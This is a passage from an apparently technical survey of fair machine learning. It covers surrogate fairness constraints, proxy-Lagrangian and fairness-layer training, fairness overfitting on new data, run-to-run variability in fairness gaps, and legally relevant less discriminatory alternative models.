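U is the gap measured by the upper surrogate, and U_min is the lowest value U can take. L is the gap measured by the lower surrogate, and L_max is the highest value L can take. The function ψ converts a distance on the surrogate's scale into a distance on the true scale. ψ(μ) is μ for the hinge pair, μ² for a squared pair, and (√((1 − p)μ + 1) − √(1 − pμ))² for an exponential pair, where p is group A's share of the population.

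These bounds apply to the right quantity, the true difference in approval rates, but for the hinge pair they are too loose to certify fairness. The upper hinge function exceeds the lower one by at least 1 at every score, so the formulas always put the two bounds at least G⁺ − G⁻ apart. That is the width of the range that contains every classifier's gap anyway. On Adult, a standard dataset of US income records, the range runs from −0.967 to 0.967. One bound alone can rule out a large gap in one direction, but the pair can never show that a classifier is within 5 points of parity.

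The method did better in practice than this suggests. Zhang, Wu and Wu tested it on Adult and a Dutch dataset, where training with hinge constraints gave much smaller true gaps than the linear and convex-concave methods. It also gave lower loss than the convex-concave method at the same gap. They loosened and tightened the constraints and measured the gap each time, so the small gaps are empirical results and do not follow from the theorem.

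### People far from the decision boundary

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies the difference between the true gap and the surrogate gap. Each person's contribution to this difference depends on how far the surrogate's value for them is from the actual decision, 0 or 1. Under the linear surrogate, someone with a score of 8 counts as much as eight people with a score of 1, although the bank makes the same decision about all of them. A few people far from the decision boundary can therefore determine whether the constraint is satisfied.

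Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers and found that people with outlier scores made up 7.61% of the test set on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on Bank Marketing, a dataset about who signs up for a bank deposit. Nearly all of them had positive predictions, so their large scores did not cancel out within a group.

A sigmoid limits each person's influence, which makes a guarantee possible. If everyone's score is far enough from zero for the sigmoid to be within γ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most ε, then the gap in approval rates on the training data is at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues print the bound as ½ε + γ, which is correct for a function that runs from −1 to +1, but their sigmoid runs from 0 to 1. In the example with eight applicants, the true gap is 0.50, and the bound is 0.66 if w = 1 and 0.503 if w = 5.

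Real data always include some people near the boundary, whose sigmoid values are close to one half, so a second theorem allows for k such exceptions. Each exception raises the bound by ½(1/N_A + 1/N_B), where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. With 100 people in each group, ten exceptions add 10 percentage points. People far from the boundary are a problem for the linear surrogate rather than the sigmoid, so this theorem is not a reason to deal with them, though Yao and colleagues take it as one.

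Yao and colleagues tested linear classifiers on the three datasets. A sigmoid with adjustable steepness left smaller gaps on test data than the linear, hinge and log-sigmoid surrogates, with less variation between runs and comparable accuracy. They then rescaled one group's surrogate during training until the surrogate gap matched the true gap. This reduced unfairness for the surrogates that can grow without limit, but sometimes slightly increased it for the sigmoids, which were already close to the count.

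### Training on the surrogate and checking the count

Cotter and colleagues, most of them at Google, found a way to keep the true criterion in training even though it has no useful gradient. They start from the same kind of game as the reductions approach, in which one player chooses the model and the other sets the weight on the fairness constraint. The first player needs a gradient. The second only needs to know whether the current model breaks the constraint, and counting decisions is enough for that. So the first player can train on a surrogate while the second checks the real criterion. With one constraint, the two players have these objectives:

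model player minimises: w₀ × error + w₁ × surrogate violation

weight player maximises: w₁ × true violation

The weights w₀ and w₁ add up to 1. Cotter and colleagues call this the proxy-Lagrangian.

Its advantage is easiest to see with a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5. The bank approves everybody, so the gap is zero, but the upper hinge bound on the gap is 1. If both players used the surrogate, the weight player would keep increasing the weight on fairness and push the model away from a solution that already satisfies the criterion. If the weight player counted decisions instead, it would measure no violation, and the model could reduce its error.

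The theorem covers the true rates, but only for a randomised classifier that mixes models from different rounds of training. It guarantees that the mixture's average violation will be close to zero on the data used for the constraint, but doesn't cover any single model in the mixture or any new data. The accuracy guarantee is weaker. The mixture will have nearly as low an error as the best model that satisfies the surrogate constraint, but there may be a more accurate model that satisfies the true criterion and not the surrogate. For neural networks, the proof also needs a nearly perfect learner in each round, much as the reductions approach does.

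Cotter and colleagues tested the method on seven problems. The table gives results on test data for the three public datasets. Each cell gives the error rate, followed by the largest constraint violation in percentage points. The constraints were versions of equal opportunity for Adult and COMPAS, and of demographic parity across five age groups for Bank Marketing.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Bank Marketing |
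|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.3% / 5.6 | 31.1% / 10.8 | 9.4% / 1.5 |
| Hinge surrogate for both players, mixture | 14.4% / 0.3 | 36.8% / 2.8 | 9.5% / none |
| Proxy-Lagrangian, mixture | 14.3% / 5.6 | 31.7% / 1.1 | 9.5% / 0.2 |
| Simpler variant, best single model | 14.3% / none | 31.0% / none | 9.5% / none |

On COMPAS, the proxy-Lagrangian method was fairer and more accurate than the hinge method. On Adult, it reduced the violation on the training data from 8.0 points to 1.8, but on test data it was no fairer than a model with no constraint. One of the Adult constraints depended on only 345 Black people with positive labels in the training set.

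The simpler variant also checks the true count, but it updates the weights by a more basic rule with no guarantee. The best single model from its training run did at least as well as the guaranteed mixture on all three datasets, apart from a negligible difference in error on Bank Marketing. Using a single model also avoids deciding people's cases at random. Keeping the last model is riskier, because training can swing back and forth between accuracy and fairness. With the hinge method on COMPAS, the last model broke the constraint by 12.8 points on the training data, compared with 11.5 points for the model trained without any constraint.

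On the training data, checking the true count usually helped. In six of the seven problems, the simpler variant's mixture had a lower error than the hinge mixture and no larger violation. The test results were less clear. In a Google task that matches business listings, with minimum detection rates for 16 countries, the proxy-Lagrangian had a lower error than the hinge method (19.8% against 25.4%) but violated its worst constraint by more (9.0 points against 2.8). Cotter and colleagues call the overall comparison inconclusive, though they advise against using a surrogate for both players. In later work, they also gave the two players different data.

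### Layers that guarantee an average

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, build the constraint into the network by adding a "fairness layer" after its normal output. The layer replaces the scores for a batch of people with the closest set of scores that satisfies the constraint, usually the set with the smallest total squared change.

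Suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 1.0 and 0.4, and the averages may differ by at most 0.1. The layer lowers every score in the first group by 0.25 and raises every score in the second by 0.25, so the averages become 0.75 and 0.65. Gradients can pass through this step, so the rest of the network learns with the correction in place. When the constraint is active, the layer removes the part of the training signal that would push the scores past the limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

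The guarantee covers group averages of the network's outputs or logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities), but not approval rates. In the example with eight applicants, both groups have an average score of zero, so the layer would change nothing and the bank would still approve 75% of one group and 25% of the other. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint on counted decisions is not convex and does not fit their layer, and they describe averages as a tractable proxy in classification. If the output is what people receive, such as a predicted wage, the average may be the right quantity to constrain.

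Even for averages, the guarantee depends on how cases arrive. It holds within each batch, and it holds across all batches if the groups' proportions stay the same. A bank that judges a few applicants at a time may have a batch with nobody from one group. When batches are small, Troxell and colleagues adjust a penalty after each batch. They prove that although individual batches may exceed the limit, the average gap across batches, weighted by batch size, will be within it in the long run.

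The layer also needs each applicant's group as an input to correct the scores, and an applicant's score can depend on who else is in the batch. Versions based on true outcomes, such as equal average scores among people who would repay, also require those outcomes, which the bank does not know when it decides.

In tests, training with the layer worked better than applying the same correction to a finished network. On 2,102 small-business loan applications, it improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 1.46% on average over 25 random splits. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, a network trained to detect smiles reached 91.8% accuracy with the layer and 88.8% with the later correction. A network trained with a heavy penalty reached only 50.1%, about the same as guessing. All three satisfied the constraint, but the constraint applied to average logits, so these results don't show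 how far the groups' rates of positive decisions differed.

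## Experiments in which fairness reached in training fails on new data

A classifier overfits on fairness when its fairness gap is smaller on the training data than on new data from the same population. Suppose a bank trains a model on 1,000 past applicants, 950 from group A and 50 from group B, and the model approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. To close this gap in the training data, the model only has to approve five more people in group B. A flexible model can do so by learning something peculiar to those five, such as an unusual combination of income and postcode. Few new applicants will share it, so the model will approve only about 50% of new applicants from group B, and the gap will return.

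The size of the smallest group determines how many decisions the model has to change. With 500 people in each group, it would have to approve 50 more people, and finding 50 peculiarities is much harder than finding five. The complexity of the model determines how easily it can change individual decisions. A large neural network can single out five people, but a weighted sum of income and debt can't. Equalized odds makes the problem worse because it splits each group by outcome. If only 20 of the 50 people in group B would repay, the model can close a ten-point gap in true positive rates by approving two more of them.

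### A bound on fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derived a bound that contains both quantities. For demographic parity, if we treat the group sizes as fixed, it is

expected overfitting ≤ √[ (n/2) × (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² × I ]

where n is the number of training records and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. (The 2s prevent division by zero when a group is empty.) I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups of the people in the training data. It measures how much you could learn about those people by inspecting the model. In words, fairness overfitting is small if both groups are large and the model depends little on which particular people it was trained on.

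With 500 people in each group, the bound is 0.09 × √I. With 950 people in one group and 50 in the other, it is 0.45 × √I, five times as large for the same total number of people. The bound for equalized odds depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome.

A neural network's weights can contain a lot of information about the training data, so this version of the bound may be too large to be useful. Laakom and colleagues therefore derived tighter versions that they could estimate. They draw records in pairs and toss a coin to decide which record in each pair goes into training. The more information the fairness gaps contain about the coin tosses, the more the model may have overfitted. On COMPAS, the estimates followed the measured overfitting closely, but each data point took 1,050 runs. A developer also can't use the bound to certify one finished model, because it describes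 an average over many possible training sets.

The same COMPAS experiments compared ordinary training with three fairness penalties, with sex as the protected attribute. All four methods produced fairness overfitting, especially with few training records. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the training and test gaps, while others increased it, sometimes to twice that of ordinary training. A penalty that increases this difference can still make the classifier much fairer to new people. For example, if a penalty cuts the training gap from 20 points to 2 and the test gap from 22 points to 6, the difference between them doubles from 2 points to 4, even though the test gap is 16 points smaller.

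Laakom and colleagues also tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. This reduced the test gap for every method and sample size they tried on COMPAS. With 2,500 training records and sex as the attribute, the gap fell from 2.6 points to 0.3 for one penalty, from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, and only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third.

They present this as support for the theorem, but the term I in the bound and the group sizes describe the records themselves, and balanced batches add no new people to the smaller group. The improvement was also larger with more data. For the first penalty, balancing removed a quarter of the test gap with 250 records and almost nine tenths with 2,500. If balancing worked mainly by preventing overfitting, it should have helped most when data were scarce. A simpler explanation is that a penalty works better when every batch contains enough people from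 both groups to measure the gap.

### Enforcing the criterion on a second dataset

If a model can satisfy a constraint by memorising the training data, one solution is to check the constraint on other data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) builds this into the two-player game behind the proxy-Lagrangian method. One player chooses the model using only the training set, and the other sets the weights on the constraints using only a separate validation set.

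The validation data affect the model only through those weights. There is just one weight per constraint, even if the network has millions of parameters, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns. Cotter and colleagues prove that the violation on new data will be close to the violation on the validation set, however complex the model is. The bound on this difference shrinks with the square root of the number of validation records, but it grows as a group's share of the data falls, so the guarantee is still weaker for small groups.

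This extends the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues from equalized odds to any constraint on average rates. The proofs require either a nearly perfect learner or strongly convex losses, but the experiments used faster algorithms that have no guarantee.

In the first experiment, Cotter and colleagues generated data on which models overfit easily and required a true positive rate of at least 97%. The two-dataset method came closer to meeting the requirement on test data but was slightly less accurate. The benefit was largest for a network with 100 hidden units and smaller for simpler models.

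They then compared the methods on four real datasets. Both players used all the training records in the one-dataset version, and each used half in the two-dataset version. The table shows the test error, followed by the largest constraint violation in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs. A negative violation means the model more than met every constraint.

| Test results | No constraint | Proxy-Lagrangian, one dataset | Proxy-Lagrangian, two datasets | Ordinary Lagrangian, one dataset | Ordinary Lagrangian, two datasets |
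|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2% / 30.0 | 17.3% / 2.2 | 19.9% / −0.8 | 18.1% / 0.1 | 19.5% / −1.2 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 15.6% / 27.8 | 22.2% / 7.3 | 22.1% / 7.2 | 23.2% / 4.2 | 26.7% / 4.1 |
| Adult | 15.6% / 7.5 | 15.6% / 1.1 | 16.9% / 0.5 | 15.6% / 1.3 | 16.5% / 0.8 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% / 4.6 | 35.3% / 3.8 | 37.8% / 0.4 | 34.9% / 2.9 | 37.8% / 0.6 |

The Communities and Crime task is to predict which US communities have high crime rates. The constraints limit the false positive rate in eight groups of communities, defined by whether the share of residents from each of four racial groups is high or low. With the proxy-Lagrangian, using a second dataset changed the result from violating the constraints by 2.2 points to meeting them with 0.8 points to spare, but the error rose by 2.6 points. The test set has only 499 communities, so one community can change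 a group's false positive rate by half a point or more. Averaging over 100 runs doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run used the same test set.

The second dataset made almost no difference on Business Entity Resolution, the Google task of matching business listings. The proxy-Lagrangian never satisfied the constraints and still violated the worst one by 4.0 points on the validation half, so part of the problem was finding a fair model at all. Dividing half of the 11,560 training records among the 16 countries with their own constraints may also have left too few records in some countries to enforce a limit reliably.

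The extra error on the other three datasets probably comes partly from training the model on half as many records. On COMPAS, the proxy-Lagrangian's training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% when the model had half the data, while its test error rose from 35.3% to 37.8%. This is ordinary overfitting, which would be less of a problem for a developer with plenty of data.

### Networks that leave the penalty nothing to correct

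The COMPAS results also show a different kind of failure, in which there was little violation to correct in training. The network trained without any constraint violated the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. Adding the one-dataset constraint therefore changed almost nothing, and the test violation was still 3.8 points.

In the extreme case, a network classifies every training record correctly and so satisfies equalized odds on the training data. A penalty on the gap in error rates between groups is then zero and has no effect, even if the network makes far more mistakes about new people from one group than from another. A demographic parity penalty still has an effect if base rates differ between groups, because a perfect classifier then violates that criterion.

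*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to this problem with experiments on chest X-rays and face recognition. The X-ray network was trained to detect five conditions, and the fairness gap was the difference in AUC between men and women. AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The table gives the average gap over the five conditions, in percentage points.

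| Training method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Disparate impact penalty | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Equal-loss penalty on validation data | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Equalized odds penalty on validation data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Disparate impact penalty on validation data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
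| Training on the group with the higher loss | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data, because the test gap rose from 4.7 to 8.7 points with the equalized odds penalty. Moving the penalty to validation data did not help, and they suggested that the network had overfitted to the penalty there too.

The test set is too small to support the first conclusion. It has 234 images, while the validation set, a random 20% of 223,413 images, has about 44,700. Suppose a network has an AUC of 0.80 for both sexes, and a fifth of the images show the condition. By a standard approximation, chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 6.5 points in the test set and half a point in the validation set. The test gaps in the table range from 2.8 to 9.1 points, roughly as expected if none of the methods had any effect.

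The validation and test sets also differ in other ways. Radiologists labelled the test images specially, and the network without a penalty had a higher average AUC for both sexes on the test set than on the validation set. The gaps on the two sets could therefore differ because the images or labels differ.

On the much larger validation set, by contrast, the average gap was 0.7 points without a penalty and between 0.5 and 1.1 points with one of the three penalties on the training data. These results show no sign that the equalized odds penalty helped, and little sign that it did harm. The gap without a penalty was so small that the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement.

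### New photographs and new people

The face recognition experiments are stronger evidence. Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks on more than 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people from CelebA. The validation set contained other photographs of the same people, and the test set contained 1,000 people who were not in the training data. These are the results for the larger of two networks. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means higher accuracy for men.

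| Training method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap | Test accuracy, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 94.9% / 90.7% |
| Equal-loss penalty, weight 0.5 | −1.3 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 95.5% / 91.6% |
| Equal-loss penalty, weight 1 | −1.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 93.3% / 89.9% |
| Larger margin for women | 0.4 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 93.8% / 85.7% |
| 30% of men's labels swapped | −11.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 94.9% / 91.8% |

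The equal-loss penalty reversed the gap in training but reduced it only slightly on the test set. Part of this difference could arise because training accuracy comes from a final layer that picks one of the known identities, while validation and test accuracy come from matching each photograph to its nearest neighbour. To rule this out, Cherepanova and colleagues also measured the final layer's accuracy on the validation photographs, and the penalty hadn't improved fairness there either.

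The larger margin is a training rule that pushes women's identities further apart. It cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of women in the training data, but on new people the gap almost doubled, from 4.2 to 8.1. Anyone who relied on the validation set would have chosen the least fair model in the table. If a system will be used on people outside the training data, the held-out data must also consist of people who were not used in training.

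Swapping labels is a cruder method. During training, the researchers gave 30% of the men's images the identities of other men, which made the men's images harder to learn. Test accuracy stayed the same for men and rose by 1.1 points for women. On the chest X-rays, however, random label changes had erratic effects on the gap and lowered performance.

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried applying the equal-loss penalty to a separate 10% of the face images. They report that the test gap became worse in every case, but their detailed results for the smaller network are more mixed. The gap was 4.8 points without the penalty, 4.3 with a penalty weight of 0.5, 6.0 with a weight of 1 and 3.2 with a weight of 3, although at a weight of 3 the network recognised fewer than one face in six. A separate dataset therefore did not reliably help here, but it did help on three of Cotter and colleagues' four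 datasets. Cherepanova and colleagues trained all the network's parameters on the penalty data, so the network could memorise those images too, whereas the two-dataset game uses its second dataset only to adjust a few weights.

### Keeping the network from fitting perfectly

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested whether the fairness penalty stops working when a model fits its training data perfectly. They used MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software that penalises differences between two groups' scores among people with positive labels. One task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people are men, and ordinary networks miss blond men much more often than blond women.

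The researchers varied the width of the network. Above a width of about 11, it could fit all the training data. A wide network's training loss and fairness gap both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, so MinDiff had nothing left to reduce. The researchers call this an "illusion of fairness".

In the narrowest network reported (width 5), the strongest penalty reduced the test gap from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the widest (width 64), the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6. The contrast is less clear at intermediate widths. At width 9, still too narrow for a perfect fit, the gap fell by 2.4 points, about the same as in two of the wider networks. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, the penalty clearly worked in narrow networks and had almost no effect in wide ones.

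If the penalty fails because the model fits the training data perfectly, preventing that fit should make the penalty useful again. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, which ends training when the prediction loss on validation data starts to rise, and flooding, which reverses the direction of the training steps whenever the training loss falls below a set level. They then gave men and women different thresholds to bring the gap within 10 points, and compared the remaining error.

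For the widest CelebA network, that error was 5.8% without MinDiff and 6.1% with it. Adding either early stopping or flooding to MinDiff reduced it to 4.7%. The comparison doesn't include early stopping without a fairness penalty, which might also have helped. But with early stopping, a stronger penalty lowered the error from 5.4% to 4.7%, which suggests that the penalty contributed. On Waterbirds, flooding helped only a little and early stopping worked better, so a developer would have to test both.

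In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) reduced the part of the network that could overfit to the fairness penalty. They trained a network on CelebA in the usual way, then froze everything except the last layer and trained a new last layer with the penalty. The second step used a balanced set with 1,569 images of each combination of sex and hair colour. The table shows the equalized odds gap (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) in percentage points.

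| What was trained | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| Last layer on balanced data, no penalty | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| Last layer on balanced data, with penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

Training the whole network produced the clearest case of fairness overfitting in these experiments, with no gap in training and a 50-point gap on new photographs. Training only the last layer, with both balanced data and the penalty, reduced the test gap to 10.7 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. The test gap was still more than three times the training gap.

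The test set contains only 180 blond men. If their true positive rate is about one half, chance can move the measured rate by about seven points in either direction. The improvement from 49.9 to 10.7 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 15.3 and 10.7 could be, since it may amount to only eight men.

Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern on UTKFace, where the task was to predict whether a person was over 35. Training the whole network gave a fairness gap of 0.2 points on the training set and 14.1 points on the test set. Training only the last layer, with balanced data and the penalty, gave gaps of 1.1 and 2.6 points, while accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1%.

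They also started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and retrained only its last layer for the two face tasks. The test gaps were 6.2 points on CelebA and 3.3 on UTKFace, but accuracy fell to 84.1% and 68.2%. The frozen features were learned without either face dataset, so they could not have memorised the training images in either one.

The small number of trainable parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues also retrained single blocks of the network, each containing several layers, and found that retraining any part except the input layer could reduce the overfitting. Retraining the first block usually gave better results than retraining the others. All these versions used balanced data, which may matter as much as the choice of layer.

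### Tests on census data

The image experiments used networks that could memorise their training data. Kliachkin and colleagues tested much smaller networks on US census data. No algorithm they reviewed has guarantees for this problem, because the usual proofs assume a smooth objective and common networks have kinks. Many proofs also assume that the constraint can be calculated exactly rather than estimated from a sample. They therefore ran experiments with four of the closest algorithms.

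The first task was to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000. The data covered 17,917 people, with 14,333 in the training set and about 1,790 in the test set. The constraint limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005, as a surrogate for the criteria in the table. The two fairness columns show the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean, in percentage points. With two groups, this is half the gap between their rates. For equalized odds, it is averaged over true and false positive rates. Each cell gives the training result, then the test result, averaged over ten runs.

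| Method | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 9.5 / 9.8 | 12.4 / 15.5 | 18.6% / 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 9.1 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 14.1 | 19.0% / 21.1% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 8.2 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 12.3 | 23.0% / 23.9% |
| ALM | 8.3 / 5.8 | 11.2 / 11.4 | 21.0% / 24.4% |
| SSL-ALM | 7.4 / 8.3 | 9.1 / 10.8 | 20.8% / 22.3% |
| Switching Subgradient | 9.6 / 10.3 | 13.9 / 16.8 | 19.1% / 21.2% |

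ALM combines an adjustable weight on the constraint with an extra penalty for violations, and SSL-ALM adds a term that stabilises the updates. Switching Subgradient reduces the error when the constraint holds and reduces the violation when it doesn't. Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that reduces both the error and the violation.

The equalized odds measure was worse on the test data than on the training data for all six methods, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The network with no fairness method had the largest increase, so the constraints did not make the overfitting worse here, unlike some of the penalties on COMPAS. Most of the improvement in fairness also held on the test data, where SSL-ALM reduced the measure from 15.5 to 10.8 points but increased the error by 1.4 points.

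With ALM, a third measure, based on how often positive and negative predictions are correct in each group, rose from 5.7 points in training to 22.1 on the test data. It changed by about one point or less for every other method. Kliachkin and colleagues do not explain the jump.

The second task used data from Virginia and compared five groups by marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the mean across groups. A network trained with a fixed penalty met all the limits on the training data, but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained algorithms tested on this task stayed within the limits and otherwise performed comparably. A developer could easily miss the fixed-penalty network's small failure, since the other four groups were still within the limit and the training results looked fine.

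A method that minimises error under a fairness constraint often produces a classifier close to the constraint's limit, so even slight overfitting can put it over the limit on new data. A developer can allow for this by training with a stricter tolerance than the classifier has to meet, though this may reduce accuracy.

Ordinary overfitting doesn't always worsen every fairness measure. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) deliberately trained boosted decision trees on only 100 records in each of ten tasks. Predictive performance fell consistently, but the effect on fairness varied by measure. The fairness gap on held-out data therefore can't be inferred from a drop in accuracy and has to be measured directly.

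Held-out data from the same source may not show how fair a classifier will be on a different population. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), classifiers trained on Californian data with the reductions approach were less fair than a plain classifier once the population changed. The paper describes this as overfitting to the source population, but it is also a case of distribution shift.

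## Experiments that retrain, select or adjust models to reach the criterion

If a classifier misses its fairness criterion, the developer can train it again. The new model will usually be about as accurate, but its fairness gap may be quite different, because training typically starts from random weights and goes through the records in random order. The split between training and test data is usually random too. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

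### How much the gap changes from run to run

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran several fairness methods on ten random splits of each of five datasets. Even for the same method, fairness differed surprisingly widely between splits. On the Adult dataset, Zafar and colleagues' method gave perhaps the best balance between accuracy and fairness to women, but its fairness varied so much that another method might be preferable. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) suggest that such variability often comes from not tuning hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training.

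A new split changes both the model and the people used to test it. One of the five datasets covers only 118 firefighters, so each of its test sets had about 39 people, and a single decision could move a group's rate by five points or more. Measuring how much the model itself varies requires a fixed test set.

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, ran each of 27 training methods for image classifiers 16 times with the same seed, data order and initial weights. The runs still differed because the software does many calculations in parallel and can round the results differently each time. With one method on CelebA, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 points. This was an extreme case, and even there the standard deviation was only 2.9 points. In a task with many object labels, the range for ordinary training was less than 0.1 points.

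Small differences matter when a model is close to a limit. Two runs of the same method scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a measure of disparate impact, so one passed and the other failed a 20% limit taken from a US legal case. A single run can also make a method look better than it is. One method for reducing bias scored 6.1% in one run, compared with 7.8% in a run of ordinary training. Over 16 runs, it averaged 8.7%, worse than the 7.4% for ordinary training. Only about a third of the 32 papers that Qian and colleagues surveyed used more than one training run.

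Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the main source of the variation. They trained small networks on one fixed data split, 50 times per setting. When only the initial weights differed, the runs' fairness gaps on an income task rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When only the order of the training records differed, the correlation was 0.04.

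Data order matters so much because the most recent batches strongly influence the model, and predictions for small groups are the least stable. In the income data, women with high incomes were the smallest combination of sex and outcome, and the share of them whose prediction changed late in training was almost twice that of any other combination. The gap kept fluctuating even after 3,000 passes through the data, so stopping one pass earlier can produce a different gap at nearly the same accuracy. Measuring this variation takes little compute, because the gaps over the last 200 passes of one run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps from 200 separate runs.

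In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) compared variation between speech recognition models with variation from the test sample. They measured differences in word error rates rather than in yes-or-no decisions. When they trained a model with six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, differed by up to 4.68 points between seeds. For a single run, the 95% interval for chance variation in the test sample was only 1.76 points wide.

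They then expanded a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and balanced it across accents. This made the sampling interval for their fairness measure nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. Checking accuracy on familiar recordings would not have revealed this spread, because the six models' error rates there differed by only 0.04 points. More varied training data helped. The seed affected fairness more than the degree of audio compression did on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of training speech, but on only six with 960 hours.

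Researchers who compare training methods have to allow for variation from both the test sample and retraining. A bank that has already chosen its model only needs to know how far the gap in the test sample might be from the gap in the population. In the loan example, sampling chance could easily produce a gap of nine points in true positive rates. With 100 times as many applicants, that figure would fall to about 0.9 points, but retraining could still produce a model with a different population gap.

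### Averaging over many models

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the unfairness reported on standard datasets comes from looking at only a few models. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the training data and usually repeated this on ten splits. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the average gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. They conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before any fairness method is applied, and that Adult is one of two exceptions.

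This conclusion depends on how they calculate error rates. In their detailed tables for mortgage and census data, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, so both are shares of everyone in the group. Equalized odds instead compares error rates among people with the same true outcome. For logistic regression on New York mortgage applications, the table shows a false positive gap of 0.2 points between white and non-white applicants. Recalculated with the denominator that equalized odds uses, the false positive rates are about 54% for white and 38% for non-white applicants, a gap of 16 points. If the COMPAS figures are also shares of the whole group, the same correction would widen their gap from 2.1 to about nine points, at the base rates of 39% and 51% given earlier.

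Their results on individual people don't have this problem. They define self-consistency as the probability that two models trained on different resamples make the same decision about someone. For random forests on COMPAS, self-consistency was below 70% for about half the people in the test set. For nearly a quarter, it was about 50%, so the decision about them depended almost entirely on which model the developer happened to train.

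One response is to let the models vote and leave disputed cases to another process. Cooper and colleagues required a self-consistency of at least 75%, which means roughly 85% of the models must agree. On Adult, this reduced the error from 17% for single random forests to 8% for the people who received a decision. The error for the rest would have been close to 40%. On COMPAS, however, the rule would leave almost half the people without a decision. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues also studied combinations of models in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, because the effects of fairness methods are often unstable across data splits.

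### Less discriminatory alternatives

Many models can have similar accuracy but make different decisions, a situation called model multiplicity. Developers can therefore train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and keep the one with the smallest fairness gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that this freedom to choose a model may also make developers responsible for justifying their choice.

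US discrimination law has a related idea, the less discriminatory alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, describe how it works in a disparate-impact case. A rejected loan applicant first shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by presenting another model that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. (Federal support for disparate-impact claims has since weakened, as described earlier.)

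*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to look for such models themselves, because plaintiffs are poorly placed to find them. It claims that multiplicity makes an alternative available in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact.

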